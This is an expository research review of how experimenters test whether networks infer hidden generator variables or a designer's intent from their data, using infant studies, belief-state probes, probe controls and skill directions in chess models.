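L compares how probable the sample is if all the balls squeak with how probable it is if only the blue ones do. Let β be the share of blue balls in the box, n the number taken out, and s the infant's initial probability that the experimenter is picking only squeaky balls. If all the balls squeak, either kind of picker draws n blue balls with probability βⁿ. If only the blue ones squeak, a selective picker is certain to draw blue, while a random one still does so with probability βⁿ. Therefore

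L = βⁿ / (s + (1 − s)βⁿ)

The table uses s = 0.5 when the experimenter reached in by hand. Shaking the box rules out selection, so s = 0 and L = 1.

Nobody told the infants how the experimenter was choosing the balls. In the by-hand conditions, she handled each ball the same way, so the infants had to infer this from the contents of the box and the number of blue balls she took out. Squeezing a single ball six times made no difference, which rules out the number of squeaks as the explanation. A network would have to make a similar inference about how its training examples were chosen.

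The experiment is weaker evidence that infants infer a purpose. A model in which infants expect people to choose selectively fits nearly as well (correlation 0.92) as one in which they work out from the sample how it was chosen (0.97). Gweon and colleagues also note that assuming the experimenter was trying to teach would lead to much the same predictions. Infants do seem to connect selection with people. According to *Young children integrate current observations, priors and agent information*, earlier research found that infants who saw a non-random sample expected that a person, not a mechanical claw, had drawn it.

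### What a teacher leaves out

If a helpful teacher shows one function of a toy and stops, the toy probably has no others worth showing. *The double-edged sword of pedagogy* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2011) tested whether 85 preschoolers reason this way, using a toy with four hidden functions, including a tube that squeaked.

| What the child saw | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found (of 3) |
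|---|---|---|
| An adult teaching the squeaker | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| The same lesson, which the adult then broke off | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| An adult finding the squeaker by accident | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 6.15 | 1.15 |

The interrupted lesson is the most informative comparison. The adult used the same words and actions as in the full lesson but then said she had to leave, so the children couldn't tell whether she would have shown them more.

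A second experiment, with 64 children, varied who was being taught. Children found an average of 0.50 other functions after being taught themselves and 0.75 after overhearing a lesson to another child, but 1.31 after overhearing one to their parent. Bonawitz and colleagues explain that a good teacher chooses examples to suit what the pupil already knows, so a lesson for an adult may leave out things a child would need. Of these results, this one comes closest to the claim that a learner represents a designer with beliefs. The children may have paid less attention when the pupil was their parent, although they learned to use the squeaker equally well.

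Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, found a limit to the effect in a study of 148 preschoolers. When an adult demonstrated a function and told the child that this was how to play with the toy, the children tried an average of 4.44 kinds of action. When the child discovered a function first and the adult then made the same comment, they tried an average of 5.75, close to the averages of 6.09 and 6.16 without teaching. The number of other functions they found did not differ reliably in statistical tests.

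Zsoldos and Király conclude that teaching and exploration can complement each other. Their result fits the sampling account fairly well. If the child came across the function, the adult didn't select it, so the adult's silence about other functions is weaker evidence that no others exist.

### Machines that assume a teacher

Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, built a program that learns from examples on the assumption that a teacher chose them. They first asked people to teach four rules about strings of characters, such as "exactly five digits", and analysed the examples given by 39 of these teachers. The teachers often gave a string that fitted the rule and then a near miss, such as 12345 followed by 1234. Each set of examples averaged 3.27 clusters of similar strings, compared with about 5 expected by chance, and the first string in a cluster usually fitted the rule.

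Ouyang and Frank then compared two learners on these examples. One assumed weak sampling, and the other assumed a teacher, using a version of the teacher formula that also favours short lessons. In one of the best cases, the assumption of a teacher raised the probability the learner gave to the correct rule from 0.25 to 0.8, but at α = 1 it made no difference.

The learners chose among only three candidate rules each time, which made the task easier. More importantly, Ouyang and Frank wrote the model of the teacher into the program. Their result suggests that a network could benefit from learning an equivalent model, but it is not evidence that training would produce one. The teachers' habits are also surface statistics, so a network could learn that near misses tend to follow correct strings without representing anyone who wanted to make the rule clear.

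Few recent studies of language models test whether the models infer why someone chose the examples they receive. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) put the models in the teacher's role. Each model saw a learner's route through a network of rewards and chose one connection to reveal. Most models' choices were best explained as those of an ideal teacher that infers which connections the learner doesn't know. The study didn't test how the models interpret a teacher's choices. *Beyond Skepticism* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It reports that older models such as GPT-4o distinguish deliberate correction from an accidentally revealed answer, but the prompts described the situation to them. Unlike domain-trained models, the models in both studies had also learned from large amounts of human text.

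### Replacing the cover story

An experimenter can't tell a domain-trained model that a teacher chose its puzzles. A token for "teacher" would mean nothing to the network until training had paired it with a teacher's puzzles, and then it would be one more regularity in the data. The network therefore must be able to infer the source of its examples from the examples themselves.

The infants could do this because they saw the whole box, including the balls the experimenter didn't pick. A network trained only on a containment teacher's puzzles never sees the alternatives, so it can't tell that frames are unusually common. One remedy is to include streams from a generator that ignores the lesson. The network can then learn to infer which source produced a stream, as it can when trained on two teachers.

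The experimenter could then use the opening of a stream the way Hayes and colleagues used fillers, presenting the same test puzzles after a teacher's opening and after a random one. If the network's answers differ, it has used the opening as evidence about the source. This is weaker evidence than the same result in people, because adults who read a cover story already understand teachers, while the network may only need to count framed puzzles.

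A better test would use the difference between strong and pedagogical sampling. For a concept whose lessons the network has never seen, it should give more probability to examples that rule out rival concepts than to other examples that fit equally well. But a simple rule such as "teachers avoid repeats" would also favour {2, 18, 202} over {2, 2, 2}, so the concepts would have to differ enough that a helpful set of examples for one looks nothing like a helpful set for another.

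## Probing for generator variables that experimenters planted

An experimenter who plants a hidden variable in a data generator knows its value at every step, and so can check whether a network trained on the data tracks it. This is much harder with ordinary data, where nobody knows for certain what the hidden variables are. Most planted variables are states of a random process, so these experiments test only the weakest claim about designers, that a network tracks a parameter of the generator. But the same methods would apply to a designer's goal, and the experiments show how easily probes can give misleading results.

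### From a hidden state to a probe

The generator is usually a hidden Markov model that emits a token at each step. Suppose the containment teacher also teaches counting, and switches lessons with probability 0.05 after each puzzle. As before, 80% of containment puzzles and 20% of counting puzzles have a frame. The current lesson is the hidden state, and the network's only input is whether each puzzle has a frame.

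Because the experimenter wrote the generator, they can calculate the belief state, which is the probability an ideal observer would give to each hidden state after the data so far:

b_t(j) ∝ P(x_t | j) · Σ_i b_{t−1}(i) · T_ij

Here b_{t−1}(i) is the previous belief in state i, T_ij is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and P(x_t | j) is the probability that state j emits the token that appeared. The sign ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1.

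From even odds, one framed puzzle raises the probability of containment to 80%. Because the teacher may then switch lessons, the probability falls to 77% for the next puzzle, and a second frame raises it to 93%. However many framed puzzles follow, it never rises above about 98%, and a single frameless puzzle after a long run lowers it to 78%. An ideal predictor needs only a running tally of framed and frameless puzzles when the lesson never changes, but here a tally would give old puzzles too much weight.

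Next, the experimenter trains a network to predict the tokens without giving it the hidden states. They then record its activations on new sequences and fit a linear probe that predicts the belief state from them. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in belief states that the probe accounts for on held-out data. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The probe's target is the ideal belief rather than the true hidden state because the tokens don't fully determine that state. After one framed puzzle, for example, the ideal belief gives containment a probability of 80%.

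This example is flawed as an experiment, though, because a high R² would show only that the network predicts frames. The ideal probability that the next puzzle has a frame is 0.23 + 0.54b, where b is the current belief in containment. Any network that predicts well must compute this probability, and a linear probe can convert it into b. To show more than frame prediction, the experimenter needs hidden states that imply the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. For instance, an opening puzzle might signal whether counting or symmetry will follow containment, while the containment puzzles are the same either way.

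In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six off-the-shelf language models long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they had designed for the study. The models' predictions took 5,000 to 10,000 tokens to settle, after which linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For the 30 new processes, belief states contain information that next-token probabilities lack, and the probes found it. They found no extra information for the other ten, as expected, because there the beliefs and next-token probabilities are linearly equivalent. These language models had learned from huge amounts of human text, so the result may not carry over to domain-trained models.

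### Controls for the probe

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may learn the answers itself rather than read them from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*. Suppose the probe has to predict the part of speech of each word in a sentence, from a list of 45. The control task uses the same list but gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which is the same wherever the word occurs. No network can have learned these labels in training, so a probe that does well on them must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

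The correction can change a conclusion. A probe with a hidden layer was 10.8 points more selective on one layer of ELMo, an early language model, than on a baseline of random representations, which suggests that it relied more on recognising individual words with the baseline. Its accuracy was nearly the same on both, at 97.0% on ELMo and 97.1% on the baseline, so accuracy alone would suggest that ELMo had learned very little about parts of speech. Linear probes were considerably more selective than probes with hidden layers and only slightly less accurate.

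An experimenter could adapt the idea to puzzles by giving each distinct puzzle a fixed, random "designer" label. If a probe learns these labels as easily as the real ones, its accuracy is poor evidence about the network.

Even a selective probe may find information that doesn't help the network with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help with the task. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing.

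Much of this came from word vectors that the networks inherited from earlier training on text. When the vectors started out random, as they would in a domain-trained model, the figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and nearly equal. In an artificial task, the networks only had to check whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random, and a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks carried less of this information, which was irrelevant to the task.

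This matters for a network trained on one designer's puzzles. If the designer's goal never changes, a probe can't learn to detect it from the training data alone, so an experimenter might show the network a second designer's puzzles. A probe could then separate the designers just because their puzzles look different, as it separated the tenses in a network trained on only one tense.

To show that the network uses a variable, the experimenter still has to intervene on the activations. With a planted variable, they can calculate what an ideal observer with the edited belief would predict, and the network's output should change to match that prediction. A change alone isn't enough, since almost any damage to the activations will alter the output.

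### A variable planted in ordinary text

Many belief-state experiments use artificial languages in which the hidden variable accounts for everything. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, planted one in ordinary-looking prose, where it was one influence among many. A small language model, Gemma-2-2B, generated the text, and at each token Jerpelea pushed its activations slightly along one of eight unrelated directions. These directions were the states of the hidden variable, and they formed a ring. At each token the variable kept its state with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of the two neighbouring states, so it stayed in each state for about 20 tokens on average.

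A student network with 110 million parameters was trained from scratch on 400,000 of these documents, each 256 tokens long. It isn't a domain-trained model, since the documents are ordinary text. The hidden variable had a faint influence, providing roughly 0.07 to 0.14 bits of evidence per token. Jerpelea could still calculate the ideal beliefs exactly, because the writer started afresh from the visible text at every token, so only that text and the current state affected what came next.

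Two control students each trained on another version of the text. The writer produced one version without any pushes. For the other, Jerpelea kept the eight directions and the 0.95 chance of staying in the same state, but made each jump equally likely to land on any of the seven other states. All scores below are for text with the ring.

| | R² for the ideal beliefs | Accuracy in naming the current state |
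|---|---|---|
| Student trained on the ring | 0.49 | 0.577 |
| Student trained on random jumps | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Ideal observer | – | 0.762 |

The student trained on unaltered text had a low R², although its activations also predicted the current state better than chance. The eight directions occur in natural text, so it had some exposure to them in training.

The score of 0.49 is weaker evidence that the student had learned the hidden process than it appears on its own. The student trained on random jumps, whose training data did not include the ring, scored about 0.41. Each token carries some evidence about the current state, and after enough tokens in one state a network can recognise it without knowing which state came before. At most the remaining 0.08 comes from knowing how the states follow one another. Jerpelea tested this interpretation on the first dwell, the part of each document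 before the variable first moves, where knowledge of the ring does not help, and found the two students indistinguishable.

Restricting the analysis to the first dwell also exposed a false result. When Jerpelea averaged the student's activations over all the tokens in each state, the eight averages lay in a circle, in the exact order of the ring. But the activations may keep traces of the previous state for a few tokens after a move, and the previous state is always a neighbour. Averaging would then pull neighbours together and produce a circle even if the network had no representation of the ring. With only first-dwell tokens, the circle disappeared from the two main directions of variation.

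Jerpelea still found a weaker ring by searching for any plane in which the averages form a circle, and repeating the search for all 2,520 ways of arranging eight states around one. For the student, the true order fitted best and accounted for 38% of the variation between the averages, while for both controls it ranked near the middle. This is fairly strong evidence that the student had learned which states are neighbours. But Jerpelea made no interventions, so the student may not use the ring to predict anything, and the study covers only one writer and one set of directions.

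In a teacher's stream, the equivalent of the ring would be the syllabus, or the order of the lessons. A probe for the current lesson would mostly measure whether the network can recognise lessons. The experimenter would need a control stream with the same lessons in a different order to test whether the network had learned the syllabus. Even then, a network can learn an order that has no purpose behind it, as it did here.

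### Separate beliefs about separate processes

A designed stream has several hidden variables, such as the lesson and its difficulty. An experimenter can edit one without changing the others only if the network represents them separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (February 2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues tested whether transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do this. They ran five small random processes side by side and merged the five outputs at each step into one of 432 tokens, with nothing in the data to show that a token had five parts.

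The belief about each process has three components with a fixed total, so it varies in two dimensions. A network could track one joint belief about all five processes, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or five separate beliefs, which take 5 × 2 = 10. If the processes are independent, the separate beliefs lose no information. The number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the network's activations fell from about 100 before training to 11 after. The beliefs about different processes also lay in nearly perpendicular directions, so an edit to one should barely disturb the others. Similar results held when some processes influenced others in a chain, and partly held for older types of network.

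Shai and colleagues then replaced some of the tokens with random ones, which made separate beliefs about the five processes less accurate. An observer can't tell which tokens are random, and this uncertainty links the beliefs about all five. The transformers' activations still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, though they gained more dimensions later when the noise was heavy. This tendency to represent processes separately is convenient for the experimenter, but it means that a network's activations can divide into neater parts than the process that produced the data.

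In November, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues extended the work to processes that respond to each other (*Beliefs in feedback*). They used pairs of automata, small machines with two or three hidden states each. Each automaton's output becomes the other's input and affects what it does next. The researchers trained a transformer to predict both outputs, and linear probes recovered the ideal belief about each automaton with an R² of at least 0.992.

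That number should be compared with the score from an untrained network, which was also high. In a version with the automata's roles swapped, probes reached an R² of at least 0.83 while the network's weights were still random, a score that would look excellent in most probing studies. The sequences were only eight steps long, and even a random network can preserve much of what is in them. Training still cut the probes' error by a factor of between 40 and 280, and probes for beliefs from shuffled sequences scored close to zero.

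The interventions are better evidence. Ehrlich and colleagues took a belief about one automaton from an unrelated sequence and wrote it into the activations, while trying to leave the belief about the other automaton alone. They then measured how much of the distance to the correct new prediction the edit had covered:

gap closed = 1 − KL(edited output ‖ target) / KL(unedited output ‖ target)

The target is what an ideal observer with the swapped belief would predict. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The calculation excludes swaps that would hardly change the ideal prediction, between a fifth and a third of the total. On the rest, the edits closed about 98% of the gap. Partial edits also produced the intermediate predictions expected from the theory, so the network wasn't just switching between memorised responses.

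Edits worked much less well on the two loops that contained an automaton that emits one of its two symbols only when it resets.

| Automata in the loop | Belief edited | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Three-state and two-state | Either one | About 98% |
| Three-state first, resetting second | Three-state | 74% |
| Three-state first, resetting second | Resetting | 90% |
| Resetting first, three-state second | Resetting | 69% |
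| Resetting first, three-state second | Three-state | −41% |

The negative figure means that the edit moved the output further from the target. This was partly because the edit damaged the encoding of the other automaton, but a version that avoided the damage still closed only 14% of the gap. Ehrlich and colleagues leave the cause to future research.

Ehrlich and colleagues also found that inverting a probe is a poor way to edit a network's activations. Probes sometimes pick out minor directions that correlate with the belief but have little effect on the output. The edits succeeded when they instead modelled how the activations change with the beliefs. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the belief, because the experimenter may have chosen the wrong direction.

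Another of their experiments bears on whether the stream should include the learner's answers when the designer reacts to the learner. In a loop of two five-state automata, an ideal observer of both outputs needs about 8 dimensions to capture 95% of the variation in its beliefs. An observer of only one output needs about 22, because its beliefs about the two automata no longer separate. In all ten comparisons of trained networks, the network that saw only one output also had the higher-dimensional representation. A stream of tasks without answers would probably mix what the network represents about the designer with what it represents about the learner, so including the answers should make the designer easier to isolate.

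### Why agent-like parts are not evidence of agents

It is tempting to conclude that these networks discovered the agents behind their data. A theorem in *Beliefs in feedback* blocks that conclusion. Take any process that produces two outputs, x and y, at each step. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(x_t, y_t | past) = P(y_t | past) · P(x_t | y_t, past)

We can treat P(y_t | past) as an agent that observes the history and produces y, and P(x_t | y_t, past) as an agent that observes the history and the new y and produces x. Multiplying these terms over every step gives back the original process exactly, so every joint process is equivalent to a pair of agents in a feedback loop.

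Suppose a program generates puzzles at random from a table, and each puzzle has a main colour and may have a frame. The theorem lets us describe the program as a frame-chooser and a colour-chooser who respond to each other's moves. A network trained on the puzzles might represent each chooser separately, and edits to those representations might work perfectly, even though neither chooser exists and the program uses only a table and a random number generator.

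Separate beliefs still carry some information about the data. The theorem's agents may have to remember the entire past, and separating them saves a network dimensions only if they are simple. Two compact parts are therefore evidence that two simple mechanisms can account for the data. This doesn't show that the mechanisms have goals, and the automata in these experiments had none. One process can also divide into agents in several ways, and nobody yet knows which division a transformer will tend to learn.

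The automata's outputs are also the data, so they resemble the players in a game record more than the editor who chose the games.

### The distribution of tasks

The task distribution is the planted parameter closest to a designer's choice. A network trained on a finite set of tasks can behave as if those were the only tasks, or as if they were sampled from a wider distribution.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test to tell these apart. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. The network received up to 16 examples, in which the output was the sum of eight inputs multiplied by those weights, plus noise, and had to predict each output from the examples before it. Raventós and colleagues drew a pool of tasks from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and trained the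 network only on that pool.

They compared the network with two ideal predictors. The pool predictor averages over the tasks in the pool as if no others were possible, giving more weight to those that fit the examples. The full-distribution predictor allows for any task the Gaussian distribution could produce. With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, the network behaved like the pool predictor and did badly on new tasks. More training on the same pool moved the network towards the pool predictor until the pool size reached a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (roughly 16,000 to 33,000). With pools above that threshold, more training moved it towards the full-distribution predictor, even though the pool predictor is by definition the best possible on the training tasks.

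*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains this as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. In one setting, the network trains on D urns filled with different mixtures of coloured balls, and each context is a series of draws from one urn. A memorising predictor works out which of the D urns the balls probably came from. A generalising predictor uses only the draws so far, adding one to each colour's count. If there are eight colours and four of the first ten balls are red, it gives red a probability of (4 + 1)/(10 + 8), or about 28%.

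They model the network as a weighted average of these two predictors. After N training steps, the log odds in favour of memorising are

η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK

ΔL is how much better memorising does on the training tasks, and ΔK is a penalty for its greater complexity. They fit three constants to the data: γ, α and one inside ΔK. Early in training the penalty dominates and the network generalises. The ΔL term grows with N, so the network may later switch to memorising. Adding tasks makes the memorising predictor more complex and its advantage smaller, which delays the switch. With only these three constants, the formula's predictions of how far networks leaned towards memorising had correlations of 0.98 or 0.99 with the observed behaviour in all three settings. Larger networks memorised more, which the model represents as a smaller penalty for complexity.

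The studies disagree about what happens when there are very many tasks. Raventós and colleagues concluded that, above the threshold, training only brings a network closer to the full distribution. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks slowly drift back towards memorising even there, though they allow that the switch might never happen if the two predictors are nearly identical. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) may partly reconcile these results. Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains and found evidence for two thresholds. Between them, a network generalises for a while and then memorises, while above the higher one it seems to keep generalising indefinitely.

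Gibson and colleagues also traced the circuits responsible. The memorising networks condensed the context into a representation of which chain was active and used it to adjust their later layers. The generalising networks instead predicted the next symbol by finding earlier occurrences of the current symbol in the context and pooling the symbols that had followed them, so they needed no variable for the chain.

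A network can thus behave as if it knows the full distribution of tasks without representing which task it is working on, let alone who chose it. This complicates designer experiments, because training on many different tasks should help a network learn something general about how the designer chooses, but may also favour circuits that contain nothing for a probe to detect.

The full distribution is also a poor proxy for what a designer wants. In these experiments it was much simpler than a long list of tasks drawn from it, and on Wurgaft and colleagues' account networks learn it because of that simplicity. A real designer's intention may be more complicated than the simplest distribution that covers the tasks. If the teacher included framed puzzles but deliberately excluded those that can be solved by colour alone, a network might generalise to all framed puzzles, including the excluded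 ones.

### When the right variable does not help

A network that represents the right variable may still fail to use it well. In *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) compared standard transformers with versions that contain a bottleneck. One part of the bottlenecked network compresses the examples into a short vector, and a second part has to answer a new question from that vector alone, so the second part can't take the shortcut of comparing the question with each example directly. The tasks included regression, pattern puzzles like those in IQ tests, and predicting the effects of switching off genes.

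On most tasks, a linear probe could read the true hidden variable from the short vector, although the model had not been trained to encode it. But the bottleneck did not generally improve performance on unfamiliar data. When the regression inputs were three times as spread out as in training, both versions did much worse, though the standard transformers did slightly better. Adding a training signal that rewarded encoding the hidden variable made little difference.

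The weak part of the network was the one that used the vector. When Mittal and colleagues replaced that part with the correct formula, the network did much better on unfamiliar data in most of the tasks where they knew the formula. The main exception was a set of regression tasks whose hidden variable was probably too complicated to infer from the examples.

A network might therefore represent containment as the teacher's goal and still predict badly once the teacher can no longer draw frames. To predict well, it would also need to have learned how the goal leads to particular puzzles under restrictions it had never met. Failing this test is weaker evidence against the network representing the goal than it first appears, so an experimenter should look inside the network before concluding that the goal is missing.

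The hidden variable may be harder to find in a standard network. When Mittal and colleagues edited the bottleneck to encode a different value of the variable, the answers changed to the correct ones for that value. They searched the standard transformers for a place where a similar edit would work and found none, although these networks solved the tasks about equally well. The standard transformers may have solved the tasks without the variable, or they may have spread it over too many layers and positions for the search to find. Ehrlich and colleagues needed no bottleneck, but their data came from much simpler processes. In a puzzle experiment, a bottleneck could give the experimenter a definite place to look for a belief about the designer. It would also push the network to summarize its context compactly, so a positive result would be weaker evidence about networks trained without a bottleneck.

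## Reading players' skill from models trained on human chess games

Chess players' skill is the best-studied hidden variable that experimenters did not deliberately put in the data. A network that can tell a strong player from a weak one should predict the next move better. Skill also varies from game to game, so researchers can train a probe to detect it.

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two models on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Each game was a string of characters such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the models learned only to predict the next character. Nobody gave them the rules or the players' ratings. The larger model, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

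### Why the first skill probe misled

An Elo rating estimates a player's strength, with higher numbers for stronger players. Karvonen first trained a linear probe to predict White's exact rating from the network's activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, only 65 points less than the 215-point average error of a probe on an untrained network.

Most of the games had player ratings between 1550 and 1900, so always guessing 1725, without looking at the moves, would be within 175 points on all of those games. Players rated 1700 and 1900 are also hard to tell apart, so even a network that represents skill well would make sizeable errors.

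Karvonen then tried an easier test, in which the probe had to tell whether a player was rated below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network, compared with 69.3% on an untrained one. This is much better evidence that the network learned something about skill from training. But the test leaves out the players in between, who make up most of the data, so 90.5% isn't the accuracy to expect for a typical player.

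An untrained network is also an easy baseline to beat, because it doesn't track the board. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) shows how much a probe can infer about a player from the board alone. Baldwin generated Othello games in which each simulated player favoured one corner, choosing the legal move nearest to it 80% of the time and a random move otherwise. A probe on a network trained on these games identified the favoured corner with 99% accuracy, but a probe on a network trained only on random games reached 93%. The second network could support this accuracy because it represented the board, and a biased player's discs cluster in one place. Only the six-point difference suggests that the first network represented the player as well.

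Baldwin's edits to the favoured corner could change the network's top move, but they never fully removed its old preference, and they disturbed its representation of the board.

Weak play probably also shows in the board position, for example in undefended or lost pieces. Probes on Karvonen's larger network identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for the untrained network, so the improvement in predicting players' skill may come partly from better tracking of the board. A stricter baseline would be a network that tracks the board but has never seen human play, such as one trained on random games.

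### Twenty random moves

To test whether the network uses what the probe finds, Karvonen averaged the network's activations separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, then subtracted the weak-player average from the strong-player average. Adding this "skill direction" to the activations should make the network predict stronger moves, and subtracting it should have the opposite effect.

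The networks then played 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. Some games started normally and others after 20 random moves. The table gives win rates, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Network and opening | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Smaller, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
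| Larger, random | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller, random | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

After random openings, the skill direction restored about half of the performance the larger network had lost, and slightly less for the smaller one. It had little effect in normal games, perhaps because the average player in the training data was already stronger than the networks.

The improvements are better evidence than the declines, because an arbitrary edit is unlikely to more than double a network's win rate. But the study didn't compare the skill direction with random directions of the same size, which would have been a useful check.

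### Weak players or unfamiliar positions

Karvonen's explanation is that the network predicts how the game will continue rather than playing to win. Strong players don't begin with 20 random moves, so the network predicts the sort of moves a weak player would make next. In support of this, the skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games that began with random moves as played by weak players.

The 99.4% figure is less decisive than it looks because the probe could output only "weak" or "strong". A random number generator produced the openings, so neither label fits. The probe was trained on human games and had no label for games unlike those.

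The rival explanation is that unfamiliar positions are harder. One way to test this is to use a network that has no weak players to imitate. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained such a network to choose the move that Stockfish rated best. It matched Stockfish's first choice on 56.3% of ordinary test boards, but on only about 30% of boards with extra pieces and 23% of shuffled starting positions.

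This apparently strong support for the rival explanation is confounded. Mészáros and colleagues point out that the network matches Stockfish less often when a position offers several good moves, even if it chooses one of them. On puzzles with a single clearly best move, it scored 67.7% on unfamiliar boards and 70.5% on familiar ones. Unfamiliarity may therefore lower performance much less than the other figures suggest, although the puzzle boards are probably less strange than boards after 20 random moves.

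Both explanations could be partly right. In the blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen calls the evidence that the model is imitating a weak player very strong, but concedes that either poor generalisation or a crude edit might explain why half of the win rate was not recovered.

The skill direction might also encode how normal a position looks, since strong players reach tidier positions. Adding it could then make the network treat a strange board as more normal and play better without estimating who was playing. A cleaner experiment would use strange positions that carry no sign of weakness, such as those from games between strong players with shuffled starting positions. If the network still played badly there and the skill direction helped just as much, the explanation that it plays badly because it infers that the players are weak would lose much of its support.

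If Karvonen's reading is right, the network represented randomly generated moves as those of a weak player, presumably because weak players were the closest source it had learned about. A network given a task by a new designer might make the same kind of mistake and represent the designer as the most similar familiar source.

### When the network is told the rating

Karvonen's networks had to infer players' skill, but Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves, receives the players' ratings as an input. Researchers can therefore change the rating while keeping the board and the weights fixed. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used this in *Playing Dumb* to investigate whether Maia-2 predicts worse moves at low ratings because it represents less about the board, or because it represents just as much but uses it differently.

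They collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating and switches to the best move at a higher one. They then trained probes to detect 172 facts about the board, such as whether the opponent can capture a queen or whether a knight is shielding its own king. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy at every rating level, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes trained at one level worked nearly as well at the others.

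The flat result is partly to be expected. The part of Maia-2 that first encodes the board doesn't receive the rating, and none of the 172 facts depends on the rating. The more informative experiments tried to recover the stronger moves from the low-rating activations.

| Change to Maia-2 | Best move predicted, ratings below 1200 |
|---|---|
| None | 14.4% |
| Amplify randomly chosen features | 16.3% |
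| Amplify features linked to the relevant fact | 42.7% |
| Retrain the output layer on the highest rating only | 80.0% |
| Retrain the output layer on all ratings | 82.8% |

The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many components, only a few of which are active at once. The random features served as a control, which Karvonen's experiment lacked. They barely helped, so the gain to 42.7% wasn't just a result of disturbing the network.

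Retraining the output layer worked much better. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate layer for each of 71 facts and left the rest of the network alone, so the activations stayed the same. Most of the gain remained when the new layer was trained only on activations from the highest rating. The activations at low ratings therefore contained the information needed for a good move, in a form that a single linear layer could use. A layer trained for one fact did poorly on positions that depended on another, so retraining probably hadn't just produced a better all-round player.

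Retraining shows only that a change at the end of the network can compensate for the rating's effect. That effect could still arise before the output layer, since the rating enters the network earlier. The probes also test 172 facts about the current board, so a low rating might reduce the network's ability to plan several moves ahead without changing the probe results.

A study of Maia-2's successor, Maia-3, suggests that the rating does change the computation. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed each of the eight-layer network's 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much the score of a given move changed. For forks, which are moves that attack two pieces at once, raising the rating from 700 to 2500 shifted the average depth of the important heads by 0.5 to 0.9 layers. The depth also shifted for blunders,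 even though they became less likely as the rating rose, so growing confidence in good moves doesn't fully explain the effect.

A variable can thus change what a network does, and where in the network the computation happens, while probes for its knowledge of the domain show almost no change. Similarly, a network might infer that its designer wants it to learn containment, and so predict different puzzles, while probes for frames and colours give the same results as before. Those unchanged results would not be evidence that the network doesn't represent the goal. To test for that, the experimenter needs a probe for the goal itself, or a way to change the network's evidence about the goal and see whether its predictions change accordingly.

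### From skill to style and goals

Skill resembles a parameter of the process that generated the games. It is not a goal, because strong and weak players usually both want to win and differ in how well they manage it. Karvonen's result therefore supports only the weakest kind of claim about what a network represents.

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found that recent positions improved Maia-3's move predictions even when the model already had both players' ratings. The improvement was largest for weak players. They suggest that players form plans and reveal weaknesses during a game, which makes their later moves easier to predict. But better prediction alone doesn't show that the network represents a plan.

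Most research on playing style doesn't test this either, because the researchers give the model a representation of each player's style. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) describes a method that fits a "style vector" to 100 games by each player and uses it to identify players. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, adapted Maia-2 with a separate vector for each of several historical champions. Both studies depend on individual players having recognisable habits, but neither shows that a network would infer those habits without such a vector.

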